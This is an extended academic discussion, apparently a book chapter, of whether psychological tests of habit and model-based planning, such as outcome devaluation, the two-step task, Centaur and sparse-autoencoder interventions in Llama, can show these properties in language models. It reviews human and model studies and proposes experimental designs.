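In the two replications of Tricomi's task, sensitivity is the change in pressing for the food that kept its value minus the change for the food that lost it. In New York, it was 0.42 − (−0.24) = 0.66 presses per second after one day of training and 0.44 − (−0.40) = 0.84 after three days. In Amsterdam, the figures were 1.41 and 1.39. If people had formed habits, sensitivity should have fallen clearly with training.

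De Wit and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failures. Rats also stay goal-directed when they can choose between responses during training, and three of the five experiments offered a choice. The training may have been too short, since a diary study found that people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made goal-directed control harder.

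Later work has had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* lists further failures to replicate Tricomi's result, including one by Pool and colleagues across several laboratories. It also reports that longer training on a phone game did reduce sensitivity to devaluation, although the more engaged players, who had more training and earned more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in one experiment and about 30% in a revised version, and they have not yet compared the task with other tests of habit.

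A language model that stayed goal-directed after long training would therefore resemble most of the people in these experiments, so the result would not show that the model lacks a human capacity for habit.

### Why continued responding is not enough

Several things besides habit can keep someone pressing for a worthless reward, and the training phase provides ways to check for them.

| Other explanation | Check |
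|---|---|
| The person never learned which action earns which reward | ask about it after training |
| The reward has not really lost its value | measure how much the person wants it |
| The person presses whatever the screen shows | compare with a reward that kept its value |
| The person was never sensitive to the reward's value | compare with brief training |

The second explanation may often apply. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that poor devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. If someone still wants the food, continuing to press for it is goal-directed.

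The comparison with brief training matters most when deciding whether to call a behaviour a "habit". A habit is an action that a cue triggers because the action earned a reward in the past when the cue was present, so behaviour during the test alone cannot show that an action is a habit. If a language model chooses a worthless reward in response to a single prompt, there is no evidence that rewards ever established that choice or that the choice once depended on their value.

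The opposite result also depends on training. A rat that stops pressing combines something it learned earlier with a new fact about the food. If a prompt states both that the left button brings apples and that apples are worthless, a model that avoids the left button has only shown that it can combine two statements from the prompt.

### Can training trials in the context replace training?

The easiest substitute is to write the training into the prompt. The context could contain 100 rounds in which the left button brought an apple and the right button brought a pear, each worth one point. The experimenter would then announce that apples are now worth nothing and ask for the next choice, without showing its result.

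The training rounds do not change the model's weights. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish a state that exists only while certain text is in the context from one that persists in a new conversation. The model's supposed training is of the first kind. It is gone if the experimenter deletes the 100 rounds, whereas a trained rat keeps what it learned after it leaves the box.

The announcement also turns the test into a test of following instructions. A model that switches to pears may be doing what the prompt implies, and a model that keeps choosing apples may have missed or misunderstood the announcement. Human experiments such as the coin task of de Wit and colleagues also use announcements, so an announcement does not by itself make a test invalid. But those participants had practised some responses 160 times, so the announcement had to compete with what this practice had left in their memory,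 whereas an announcement in a prompt competes only with earlier text.

An experimenter could make the test closer to the rat experiment by not announcing the devaluation. After the 100 rounds, the context could describe a visit to a market where nobody gives points for apples. The model would have to connect this with the earlier rounds to see that the left button is no longer useful. Success would be evidence of goal-directed choice within a session, but failure would still not be evidence of habit, because the model might have missed the connection.

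The experimenter could imitate overtraining by comparing a record of 10 rounds with one of 500. If the longer record made a model less sensitive to the market visit, the result would resemble the one in rats. But language models also tend to repeat text in their context, and a longer record contains more text to repeat.

### How earlier choices in the context affect later ones

There is good evidence that this tendency can be strong. When an AI agent's call to a software tool fails, the surrounding program usually adds the call and the error message to the context so that the model can correct the mistake. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. The probability of the failed call, among four possible actions, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the error message. When the models wrote the most probable continuation,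 they wrote exactly that call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

Gumaan also replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked. This splits the change in the log-probability of the failed call into two parts:

total change = effect of the call's own text + effect of reading that it failed

The text of the call accounted for 83% of the change. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect, but an instruction not to repeat the call did not help.

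In these experiments, as in devaluation, an action continues although its result is bad. Unlike a devalued action, the failed call had never worked, so it could not be a habit, but the models still became more likely to repeat it. Larger models may do this less. In a devaluation test, the experimenter could control for repetition by describing the earlier rounds in different words from the answers the model has to give.

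Language models also repeat actions in simple choice tasks. The Decoder's *Large language models often struggle with decision-making* reports on *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, a 2025 preprint from JKU Linz and Google DeepMind that tested Google's Gemma 2 models over 50 choices. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, mostly chose whichever action had appeared most often, even if it had not been successful. It did so in 96% of cases when the context repeated an action several times. Larger models did this less often but tended to settle too early on an action that had earned a reward.

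In another part of the research, the models used a standard method to work out the best action and identified it correctly 87% of the time. In 58% of those cases they chose a different action, usually one that had worked before. So in about half of all cases (0.87 × 0.58 ≈ 0.50), a model identified the best action but did not take it. This looks more like habit than simple repetition does, because the models' choices did not follow their own correct answers. However, no reward had lost its value, and the researchers did not compare short and long training. A model may also prefer an action that was rewarded in the past because it overestimates the action's future reward, which would be a prediction error and not a habit.

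Reversal learning comes closer to devaluation, because the odds of reward do change. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, had three models choose between two planets for 250 rounds, with 200 games in each condition. Each choice won or lost 100 coins. At first one planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%. The odds then became equal, later reversed, and continued to cycle. The table gives the results for this condition, with human data for reference.

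| | Switched after a loss | Rounds spent on the old planet after a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 |
| Gemini-3 | 23.5% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 19.6 |

Each set of odds lasted at most 16 rounds, so DeepSeek often kept choosing the old planet until the odds had changed again. This resembles the persistence of an overtrained rat, but slow learning can explain it. In a model-free account that Wang and colleagues fitted to the choices, DeepSeek had a learning rate of 0.421 after wins and 0.026 after losses. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and the current value of a planet is 0.6, one round changes the value as follows:

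- After a win: 0.6 + 0.421 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.768
- After a loss: 0.6 + 0.026 × (−1 − 0.6) = 0.558

Such a learner needs about four losses to undo one win, so it stays with the old planet for a long time even though its choices depend entirely on its learned values.

The experiment also differs from devaluation because the coins keep their value and only the chance of getting them changes. The models see the result of every choice, so they can learn the new odds during the test. The rat experiment deliberately prevents this learning. The models also have their whole history in the context, and the prompt warns them that the better planet may change. The results therefore do not distinguish goal-directed from habitual choice.

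### Changing the reward and changing the route

A system that passes a devaluation test may still not plan step by step. It could use a successor representation, which stores how often each place is likely to follow from the present one. To value an action, the system multiplies the expected visits to each place by what that place is worth and adds up the results:

value of an action = sum of (expected visits to a place × worth of that place)

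In a hypothetical building, the left door leads through one hall to cheese, and the right door leads through another hall to water. A hungry animal learns to go left. The experimenter then either makes the cheese worthless or swaps it with the water. If the two are swapped, the animal sees the change by starting from the halls, without passing through the doors again.

| Learner | What it stores | After the cheese loses its worth | After cheese and water swap places |
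|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | the value of each door | goes left | goes left |
| Successor representation | where each door finally leads | goes right | goes left |
| Planner | every step of each route | goes right | goes right |

The successor representation handles devaluation because it stores the value of the cheese separately from the route. It fails after the swap because it stores "the left door eventually leads to cheese" as one fact, and correcting that fact takes new trips through the door. Mugan and colleagues draw the same contrast between quick adjustment to changed rewards and slow adjustment to changed consequences. A good test of planning therefore needs to change both rewards and consequences.

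CogEval, a set of planning tests for language models that Momennejad and colleagues published in 2023, includes both. Like devaluation, its reward changes require a model to combine a known route with a new reward. But the models read about the places and rewards in a prompt, so they have no trained action that could have become a habit. They can also look back at the description of the building, whereas the table assumes the learner has only its stored summary. Success after a swap might therefore mean only that the model reread the text.

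### Can pretraining count as the training phase?

A language model's weights are the product of long training. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training on text, the model may have seen a famous puzzle and its answer many times. An experimenter could treat this exposure as overtraining and change the puzzle so that the familiar answer is wrong.

Some results described earlier fit this idea. For example, GPT-3 answered "10 cents" to the altered bat-and-ball problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave reworded acts almost the same moral ratings as the originals. In both cases, a familiar cue seems to prompt a familiar response even though the facts have changed.

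The comparison with habit is weak, however. The experimenter does not know how often the puzzle appeared in the training data and cannot produce an otherwise identical model that was trained on it only a few times. Pretraining also has no reward equivalent to a rat's food pellet, so there is no outcome to devalue later. Changing the puzzle changes which answer is correct, which is more like moving the food to a different lever than devaluing it. The model may also have treated the change as a typing error.

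A developer with access to the training text could remove some of the uncertainty by counting how often each puzzle appears and testing copies of the model saved early and late in pretraining. If persistence grew with the number of appearances, that would resemble the effect of overtraining. But later copies have also learned more about everything else, including how to read a puzzle carefully, so the experimenter would need to compare common and rare puzzles of equal difficulty within the same copy.

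### Training identical copies with rewards

Reward training can give a model a real training phase by changing its weights. The developer scores the model's own responses and adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. An experimenter can set the length of training and the reward for each response, and can give identical copies of the model different training histories.

Schulz and Scheuber have designed a devaluation experiment of this kind to compare two explanations of compulsivity, the repetition of an action despite unwanted results. One is weak goal-directed control, and the other is overly strong habit formation. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to give rewarded responses as well as healthy people did, but they knew less about what each response earned. When told that some rewards were now worthless,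 the patients were more likely than healthy people to keep responding for them. Either explanation could account for these results. De Wit and colleagues found that longer training did not produce habits in healthy people on similar tasks, and they regard this as support for weak control.

The proposed experiment has five steps:

1. Train one copy of an agent briefly, and an identical copy at length, to give certain responses to certain cues for rewards.
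2. Make one of the outcomes worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent.
3. Test both copies without feedback, so that they cannot learn from the test.
4. Ask which response earns which outcome.
5. Silence the part of the network that links the cue directly to the response, and test again.

The two explanations lead to different predictions for an agent that keeps responding for the worthless outcome.

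| Explanation | Effect of training length | Knowledge of what each response earns | After silencing the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | keeps responding after brief and extended training alike | impaired | keeps responding |
| Excess habit | keeps responding only after extended training | intact | stops responding |

Schulz and Scheuber have not run this design. They expect the first two columns to be less informative than the third, because published descriptions of habits could lead a language model to behave as the excess-habit explanation predicts. They would therefore check these columns against forecasts by other models and against a told copy, which is given the training history as text but is not trained on it. Silencing a pathway leaves the prompt unchanged, so the prompt cannot explain a difference in behaviour. This step corresponds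 to disrupting the dorsolateral striatum in rats. It is also the hardest step, because goal-directed and habitual processing would have to occur in distinguishable parts of the network, and current models rarely have such a clear division.

Another explanation of habit is that recently repeated actions become stronger whether or not they earned a reward. Schulz and Scheuber leave it out because it makes the same predictions as excess habit here. It deserves a separate test in language models, since Gumaan's models became more likely to repeat calls that had only ever failed. An experimenter could train an additional copy of the model to give the same responses just as often, but with rewards that do not depend on those responses. If this copy also kept responding after devaluation, repetition would be enough to explain the result.

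### What the design would still need

Reward training could teach a copy to answer "left" when it sees a blue lamp without teaching it anything about the outcome, because the reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the weights. This copy would keep responding after both brief and extended training, would fail the knowledge test and would not change after silencing. It would therefore match the row for weak goal-directed control, even though it had not learned the facts that such control requires.

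The game should therefore give each outcome a name and a use. For example, responding to a blue lamp could earn red tokens and responding to a green lamp could earn yellow ones, and the model could exchange both for points. The experimenter should also confirm that some briefly trained copies stop responding when their tokens become worthless. Rats meet this condition after moderate training, and without it, it is hard to interpret why an extensively trained copy keeps responding.

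The devaluation phase has to leave out the original responses, just as the rats ate their pellets away from the lever. If a copy answered "left" during this phase and earned nothing, training would directly make "left" less likely, and even a model-free learner would pass the test. The copy should instead learn in a separate exchange game that red tokens no longer earn points.

Part of the necessary method already exists. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on a two-button game. Each copy played 512 times. One copy in each pair usually earned a reward when it pressed B and then A, and its twin received the same rewards whatever it pressed. Across eight pairs, the copies whose presses affected their rewards pressed B then A in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, compared with 634 for their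 twins. Schulz then cleared the prompt, so only the weights carried the history into the next stage.

The experiment has the controlled reward history and identical copies that a devaluation test needs, but it does not make any outcome worthless or compare brief with extended training. The rewards did not establish the response either, because Schulz had already trained the model on examples of the correct sequence before the rewards began. Schulz measured how quickly the copies learned a new version of the game. The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved by an average of 4.02 percentage points more than the copies they were paired with (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16), and they did better in all eight pairs.

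That result complicates a devaluation test. If the reward history affects how quickly a copy learns later, two copies with different histories may also differ in how quickly they learn that the red tokens are worthless. The slower copy would keep responding because it still valued the tokens, and an experimenter could mistake this for habit. Tricomi and colleagues checked for the corresponding problem in people by asking them after the meal how pleasant each food was, and found that the food they had eaten had lost its appeal equally in both groups.

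The experimenter could let each copy of the language model choose between red and yellow tokens in a new setting with no lamps. Suppose both copies always choose yellow there and can identify which response earns which colour. If the briefly trained copy then stops responding to the blue lamp and the extensively trained copy continues, the second copy's response has persisted even though it can identify the outcome and always chooses the other token when given the choice. This would match the pattern in overtrained rats.

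## Does "model-based" mean the same thing in a language model as in a person?

Psychologists often treat model-based choice and goal-directed action as the same property, which the two-step task and outcome devaluation measure in different ways. Whether a language model has this property depends on what "model-based" means in people, and psychologists disagree about that. Some habits produce the pattern of choices interpreted as planning in the two-step task, and some people who plan do not show that pattern.

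### Habits that look like planning

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated players with different strategies on the original task and on a simpler version. In the simpler version, each ship reaches its usual planet 80% of the time and each planet has only one alien. The chance of treasure is 80% on one planet and 20% on the other, and these chances swap from time to time.

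One simulated player uses the last result as a cue for its next choice. It learns by trial and error which ship yields the most reward after each of four results.

| Last result | Ship the player learns to take |
|---|---|
| treasure on planet X | ship X |
| treasure on planet Y | ship Y |
| junk on planet X | ship Y |
| junk on planet Y | ship X |

Suppose this player takes ship X, lands on planet Y after a rare flight and finds treasure. It then takes ship Y, as a planner would, but it does not represent where ship Y goes. Treasure on planet Y suggests that planet Y is currently the better one, so taking ship Y after that result has usually led to treasure. The player has learned this connection from rewards, as a rat learns to press a lever. Its four responses match the published rule about rare flights, although it did not learn them from an article.

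Another simulated player assumes that one planet is good and the other bad, and estimates which is which. If it starts from even odds, finding treasure on planet Y raises its estimate that Y is the good planet to:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

A second treasure there raises the estimate to about 0.94, if we ignore the small chance that the planets have just traded places. The player takes ship Y whenever it believes that planet Y is good, but it does so as a fixed response, without considering where the ship flies. Akam and colleagues call this a latent-state strategy because the player infers a hidden (latent) fact about the world.

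Both strategies produce the planning pattern in the usual analysis of stay probabilities. Including earlier rounds in the analysis distinguishes the player that relies on cues from a planner, because only the latest round affects that player's choices, while earlier rounds have a gradually fading influence on a planner's. The latent-state player still looks like a planner in this analysis. To tell the two apart, Akam and colleagues had to fit full models of the latent-state and planning strategies to the choices.

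Players have a reason to learn such strategies in the simpler version. A basic model-free learner found treasure in 59.4% of rounds, and a planner found it in 64.9%. The latent-state player did about as well as the planner, and the cue player did better than the model-free learners. In the original task, where planning earns no more than simpler strategies, the cue strategy produced only a weak planning pattern.

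GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned the four responses during a game, since 20 rounds give only about five examples of each result. If it used them, it learned them in training. A latent-state strategy would have been easier, because the ships' names in the *CogBench* prompt link each ship to a planet. A language model could estimate which planet is better and choose the ship with the same letter. Changing the routes is the only way to tell whether the model treats that letter as a fact about the ship's route or as a fixed association.

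*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a version of the task in which the common and rare routes occasionally swap, so treasure on planet Y does not consistently predict which ship will lead to treasure. A planner can adapt to the new routes, but a fixed rule for responding to the last result stops working.

Even an ordinary model-free learner can show the planning pattern if the experimenter changes the design. In the simpler version of the task, Akam and colleagues found a clear interaction between reward and flight (p < 10⁻¹⁰) in a learner that ignored the type of flight altogether. The explanation has three steps:

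1. The learner tends to choose the better ship when its past rewards already favour that ship strongly.
2. The better ship produces more common flights to treasure and more rare flights to junk.
3. The learner therefore often repeats its choice after these two outcomes, because it already preferred that ship before the round began.

Adding a term to the regression for whether the player chose the better ship removed the false interaction. In the original task, the effect was too small to matter. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) also found that small design changes can produce the interaction in purely model-free learners. Researchers who simplify the task for language models could therefore create the pattern they are looking for.

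### People who plan with the wrong idea of the game

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that people mostly plan in this task. They say the usual mixture of planning and model-free learning may come from people who plan with a mistaken idea of the rules.

In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) gave 21 people a magic-carpet version of the task and 24 people a spaceship version, each with a story that explained why the rare flights happen. With these more detailed instructions, people made mainly model-based choices and showed little or no sign of simple model-free learning. The researchers also simulated purely model-based agents with inaccurate ideas of the task, and found that the standard analysis could misclassify them as using a mixture of model-based and model-free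 learning.

Suppose a player believes that each ship will repeat its last flight. Ship X strays to planet Y, where the player finds treasure. The player concludes that ship X now flies to planet Y, and takes it again. The player is planning, but the choice looks like model-free learning. Akam and colleagues simulated planners that revised their idea of the routes after each flight. The more these planners relied on the latest flight, the weaker the interaction became and the stronger the main effect of reward.

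A language model could make the same mistake with the *CogBench* prompt, which does not mention that ships can stray. Its low score would then reflect a wrong belief about the routes. *CogBench* also sets the average person's score to 1. If a clearer story leads most people to plan, that average depends on how well the experimenters explained the game, and so does GPT-4's position above people.

Instructions matter in other research as well. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant*, conclude that people's explicit knowledge of the task is the main influence on how model-based their actions are. But Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found signs in people's mouse movements that they knew the structure even when they did not choose in a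 model-based way. A low model-based score can therefore come from not knowing the task's structure, having a false belief about it, or failing to use correct knowledge.

People may also compute values from a model of the world without deliberating. Melnikoff and colleagues (2025) studied 2,572 people and found model-based computation in automatic evaluations, the quick likes and dislikes that people form without meaning to. Binz and Schulz described GPT-3's approach as both "deliberate" and "model-based", but these are separate claims. GPT-3's failure on the Cognitive Reflection Test is evidence mainly against the first.

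### Do two-step scores agree with devaluation tests?

If the two-step task and outcome devaluation measure the same property, people who score high on one should also score high on the other. Friedel and colleagues found this relation in a small group of healthy people in *Devaluation and sequential decisions* (2014). Gillan and colleagues tested for it in two separate samples in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015). Participants did a sequential choice task, and the experimenters then made one of its rewards worthless. Participants who had been more model-based during learning responded more to the loss of value.

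*Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* (Sjoerds et al., 2016) compared the two-step task with a devaluation test in which people must suppress a response once its outcome is worthless. Model-based control had only a modest positive correlation with success on that test, and model-free control had no clear relation to it. General abilities such as visual short-term memory appeared to explain part of the correlation.

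The two-step task and the devaluation test therefore agree somewhat in people, but a person's two-step score is a poor substitute for a devaluation test. A language model's two-step score would be an even weaker basis for predicting how the model responds to devaluation, because even a well-established relation in people may not hold in models. In Hou and colleagues' data, two working-memory tasks that correlated in people hardly correlated in language models.

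### What could produce the pattern in a language model?

At least four processes could produce the planning pattern in a language model. The model could work out each ship's value from the routes and the planets' values, as the word "model-based" implies. It could apply a rule learned from articles about the task. It could use a strategy, learned in training, that works across many similar games. A reasoning model could also write out the calculation before choosing.

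*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Jane Wang and colleagues, 2018) shows how a general strategy can arise. The researchers used model-free reinforcement learning to train a recurrent neural network on a series of related tasks, then fixed its weights. A recurrent network carries information forward in its internal activity. Because that activity changed with each choice and reward, the network could still learn within a new task, and it showed the planning pattern in a two-step task. This is called meta-reinforcement learning because slow learning across many tasks produces a faster way of learning within each one. In-context learning in a language model is similar, although the model's training consists mostly of predicting text.

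Each process would leave different traces.

| Process | Observation that would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| Computing values from the routes | choices change as soon as the model learns of new routes |
| Applying a published rule | the model switches after a rare flight to treasure even when its usual planet is clearly better |
| Using a strategy learned across games | the model does well in familiar kinds of game but fails when the routes change in an unfamiliar way |
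| Calculating in the written reasoning | choices follow a number that the experimenter has altered in the reasoning |

A notice about new routes would be an especially useful test. Suppose that both planets start at 0.5, and ship X makes its usual flight to planet X and finds treasure. The value of planet X rises to 0.75, as in the earlier example. The prompt then announces that the two ships have exchanged routes. A planner now values the ships as follows:

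- Ship X: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- Ship Y: 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675

The planner switches to ship Y. A model-free learner stays with ship X because that ship has just led to treasure. The cue player also takes ship X, its usual response to treasure on planet X. The latent-state player does the same because it still believes that planet X is good. A follower of the published rule also stays if it counts the last flight as common, but switches if it judges that flight by the new routes. To identify such a follower, the experimenter would also need the diaries described earlier, for which planning and the rule lead to different choices.

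As a control, another notice could say that the ships have exchanged colours, which should not affect the choice. Similar designs exist. For example, *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes simulations of a two-step task in which explicit signals mark each exchange of routes.

A language model could fail this test and still be like people. Momennejad (2017) reports two behavioural studies in which people adapted more flexibly to changes in rewards than to changes in the sequence of events, as the successor representation predicts.

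A strategy learned across many games, like a method learned from a book, can also be model-based if it combines the routes with the planets' values.

### What Centaur shows about prediction and planning

The dispute over what a good match with human behaviour proves has centred on Centaur, which Binz, Schulz and colleagues presented in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They added a small set of weights to Llama 3.1 70B and trained those weights on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in text form with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The training raised the probability the model assigned to each person's next choice, given the text of the session so far.

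Centaur's training data included the spaceship version of the two-step task, and its developers then tested how well it predicted the choices of people who had played the magic-carpet version. They measured prediction error as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. Guessing at random between two options gives an error of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693. Centaur's error was 0.51, which means it typically gave the person's choice a probability of about e^(−0.51) ≈ 0.60. A standard model that mixes planning with model-free learning had an error of 0.61 (a probability of about 0.54), and Llama without the extra training had an error of 0.63 (about 0.53).

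Centaur's success with the new story shows that it does not depend on words such as "spaceship", but not that it plans. When Centaur played the game by itself, its scores formed two clusters, one mainly model-free and one mainly model-based, much like human players' scores. The same weights can therefore produce both kinds of player. A model-basedness score describes the player that Centaur is imitating in that session, and is weak evidence of how Centaur produces the imitation.

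Some critics suspected that Centaur takes shortcuts. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports that Liu and Ding removed the task instructions from four experiments, and that Xie and Zhu tested how well Centaur could predict choices from earlier choices alone. Centaur kept much of its accuracy in these tests. A system that predicts well without the rules might be continuing a pattern in the choices.

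The researchers behind *Small Foundation Models* tested this more widely, using eight smaller models that they had trained on the same data. They removed parts of the prompt in 27 experiments and measured how much of the original improvement over guessing remained:

retained share = (error from guessing − error with the shortened prompt) / (error from guessing − error with the full prompt)

| What the prompt contained | Average share retained |
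|---|---|
| everything | 1.00 |
| everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| earlier choices, with placeholders such as "some points" for what people saw and earned | −0.12 |
| earlier choices and a minimal list of options | −0.26 |

A negative share means that the predictions were worse than guessing. The models therefore made little use of the instructions but depended heavily on what people had seen and earned. This dependence is evidence against the simplest shortcut, in which a model only continues the sequence of choices. It does not show that the models represent routes, because a model-free learner and the cue player also depend on what happened in each round. The researchers say that such models are not theories of how people choose, and propose using them to estimate how much of human behaviour is predictable at all.

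With enough additional weights, a model with 0.6 billion weights predicted the behavior of new participants in the training experiments as well as a 70-billion-weight reproduction of Centaur did. Larger models had a clear advantage only on experiments outside the training collection. Predicting behavior closely on familiar tasks therefore does not require the abilities that distinguish large models from small ones.

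### Can other models match Centaur?

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a different objection, that a model's fit to human choices is weak evidence of a human-like process if general-purpose models fit about as well without special training. The researchers gave five general-purpose models instructions for the spaceship game and a file from which to retrieve information about each round. The errors were 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.55 for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1. All five were lower than the published errors for the standard cognitive model and Llama 3.1, and close to Centaur's 0.51.

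The comparison is seriously limited because it covers only 300 human decisions from 150 rounds. Maverick and Centaur did not differ significantly in an approximate test (p = .095), but with so few decisions, this does not show that they are equally good. The other four models did significantly worse than Centaur.

The researchers could read Centaur's probabilities directly, but for the other models they asked for each decision 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's choice. They did this at temperature zero, so the counts reflect leftover randomness in the service more than the models' own probabilities. The researchers advise against treating the two estimates as equivalent.

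Another problem was that the file listed whether each alien would provide treasure in each round, which a human player cannot know before choosing. When the researchers removed the current round's outcomes, the error rose to 0.669 for Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to the error from guessing. The experiment therefore does not show that untuned models can predict people as well as Centaur does from the same information. Its logical point still holds, since very different processes can produce the same choices.

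Brain data do not settle the question either. Centaur's developers used its internal activity to predict brain scans of people playing the two-step task, and found that the extra training improved the predictions. The LAPITHS researchers replied by asking general-purpose models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions. The patterns correlated with the human ones at 0.86 to 0.93, but the prompt included an example of a typical pattern. A model could do well by copying that example, as the researchers partly acknowledge. These correlations also can't be compared with Centaur's highest, about 0.37, because it came from a different method.

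*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* gives a stronger reason for caution. It predicted brain activity in 10 people during the two-step task. Groups of internal features from a language model gave an average correlation of 0.355, compared with 0.339 for BERT, a much older and smaller language model. Since BERT did almost as well, much of the match probably comes from general information about the text and the stage of the game, and doesn't require planning.

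### What researchers have found inside Llama

Researchers can get more direct evidence about the process by changing one of a model's internal representations and observing what happens to its behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* did this with Llama 3 70B in the simplified two-step game described earlier. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is meant to represent one thing.

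The researchers looked for temporal difference errors, the signals that Q-learning uses to correct its values:

error = reward + γ × (best value available next) − (current value of the action)

The discount γ determines how much later rewards count. Suppose going left currently has a value of 4, brings no immediate reward and leads to a place where the best option is worth 6. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4. A learner with a learning rate of 0.5 then raises the value of going left from 4 to 4.7.

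One feature in the 34th of Llama's 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the errors of a Q-learning program fitted to Llama's choices. The feature also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or routes partway through a game. The correlation accounts for about a third of the variation, and it is probably an overestimate because it was the highest the researchers found among many features.

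The interventions are therefore stronger evidence than the correlation. Switching the feature off made Llama play worse and made its choices less like Q-learning's. Forcing the feature to a strongly negative value weakened the value-like and error-like signals in later blocks. Switching off a control feature, the one that correlated least with the errors, did not make the choices less like Q-learning's. That comparison would be more convincing if the control feature had been equally active during the game, because removing an inactive feature changes little.

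The results were similar when Llama predicted the moves of 50 Q-learning programs on a 5 × 5 grid. Llama predicted the same moves better when the prompt showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones, so it was using the rewards and not just copying the sequence. Switching off four error-like features clearly reduced its accuracy, while switching off four unrelated ones had little effect.

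These experiments are good evidence that Llama computes something like a prediction error and uses it to choose, but they do not show whether Llama is model-based. Prediction errors are characteristic of model-free learning, but a planner also needs them to update the value of a planet after finding treasure or junk. Daw and colleagues found that the error signal in the human striatum reflected both model-free and model-based learning.

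Another experiment in the same research comes closer to the representation that planning requires. Llama read a sequence of 401 names from a random walk, without rewards, through a network of 15 places in three groups. After about 100 steps, Llama almost always predicted a place that could come next, and some internal features correlated strongly with a successor representation of the network. Llama can thus learn from a text which places follow one another. The experiment did not test whether it uses this knowledge to choose between actions.

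A further intervention could test this in the spaceship game. Researchers would first have to find the features that represent each planet's value and each ship's route, which may be difficult. They could then raise the value of planet Y inside the model without changing the prompt. A planner should become more likely to take ship Y. If the researchers also swapped the model's representations of the two routes, the planner should become more likely to take ship X instead. A latent-state player would respond to the higher value but not to the swap, because it has a fixed response to each planet. The planner's result would meet Borsboom's condition that the attribute exists and causes the score.

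### Does the mechanism have to be human?

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* holds that matching behaviour is not enough and that a model of human cognition must also share relevant parts of the human mechanism. It judges Centaur against four requirements for the two-step task:

| Requirement | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| feedback updates the system's parameters during the game | 1/3 | no |
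| the system values actions by using the routes between states | 1/3 | no |
| information persists between the first choice and the result | 1/6 | yes |
| memory has a limited, human-like capacity | 1/6 | no |

Centaur therefore gets a structural score of 1/6, or about 0.17. Varying the weights by 30% does not change the general conclusion, but the choice of requirements matters more than their weights.

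Functionalists reply that a mental state or process depends on what it does within a system, not on the material or machinery that does it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* traces this view to Hilary Putnam's work in 1960 and objects that an aeroplane flies without explaining how a bird does. The analogy supports only a limited claim, because an aeroplane does fly even though it is a poor model of a bird's wing. Similarly, a language model could plan without being a good model of how people plan.

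However, "model-based" is more specific than "does well at the game". It refers to an algorithm that combines the routes with the values of the places they lead to. A latent-state player can earn as much treasure without doing this, so a purely behavioural form of functionalism is too permissive. But the definition doesn't require neurons or a particular memory size. A person who plays with a written diary has fewer memory limits and can still plan.

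By this standard, only the requirement about routes is essential to being model-based. Human-like memory limits matter to a theory of people, but not to the definition of planning. Updating parameters is not essential either, since Wang's network adapted to new games with fixed weights. The LAPITHS researchers entered "no" for Centaur's use of routes because it has no explicit mechanism for the calculation, and they regard any planning-like behaviour as a merely functional match. But a neural network could represent the routes without a separate component for them. The researchers did not look inside Centaur for such a representation, so "unknown" would be a better entry.

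In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf warn against two kinds of human-centred bias. The first is overlooking obstacles, such as an unsuitable prompt, that prevent a language model from showing an ability it has. The second is denying that a model has an ability because its method differs from the human one. Requiring human-like memory limits would be an example of the second bias, but the requirement about routes would not, because it would equally exclude a person who used the four-response habit.

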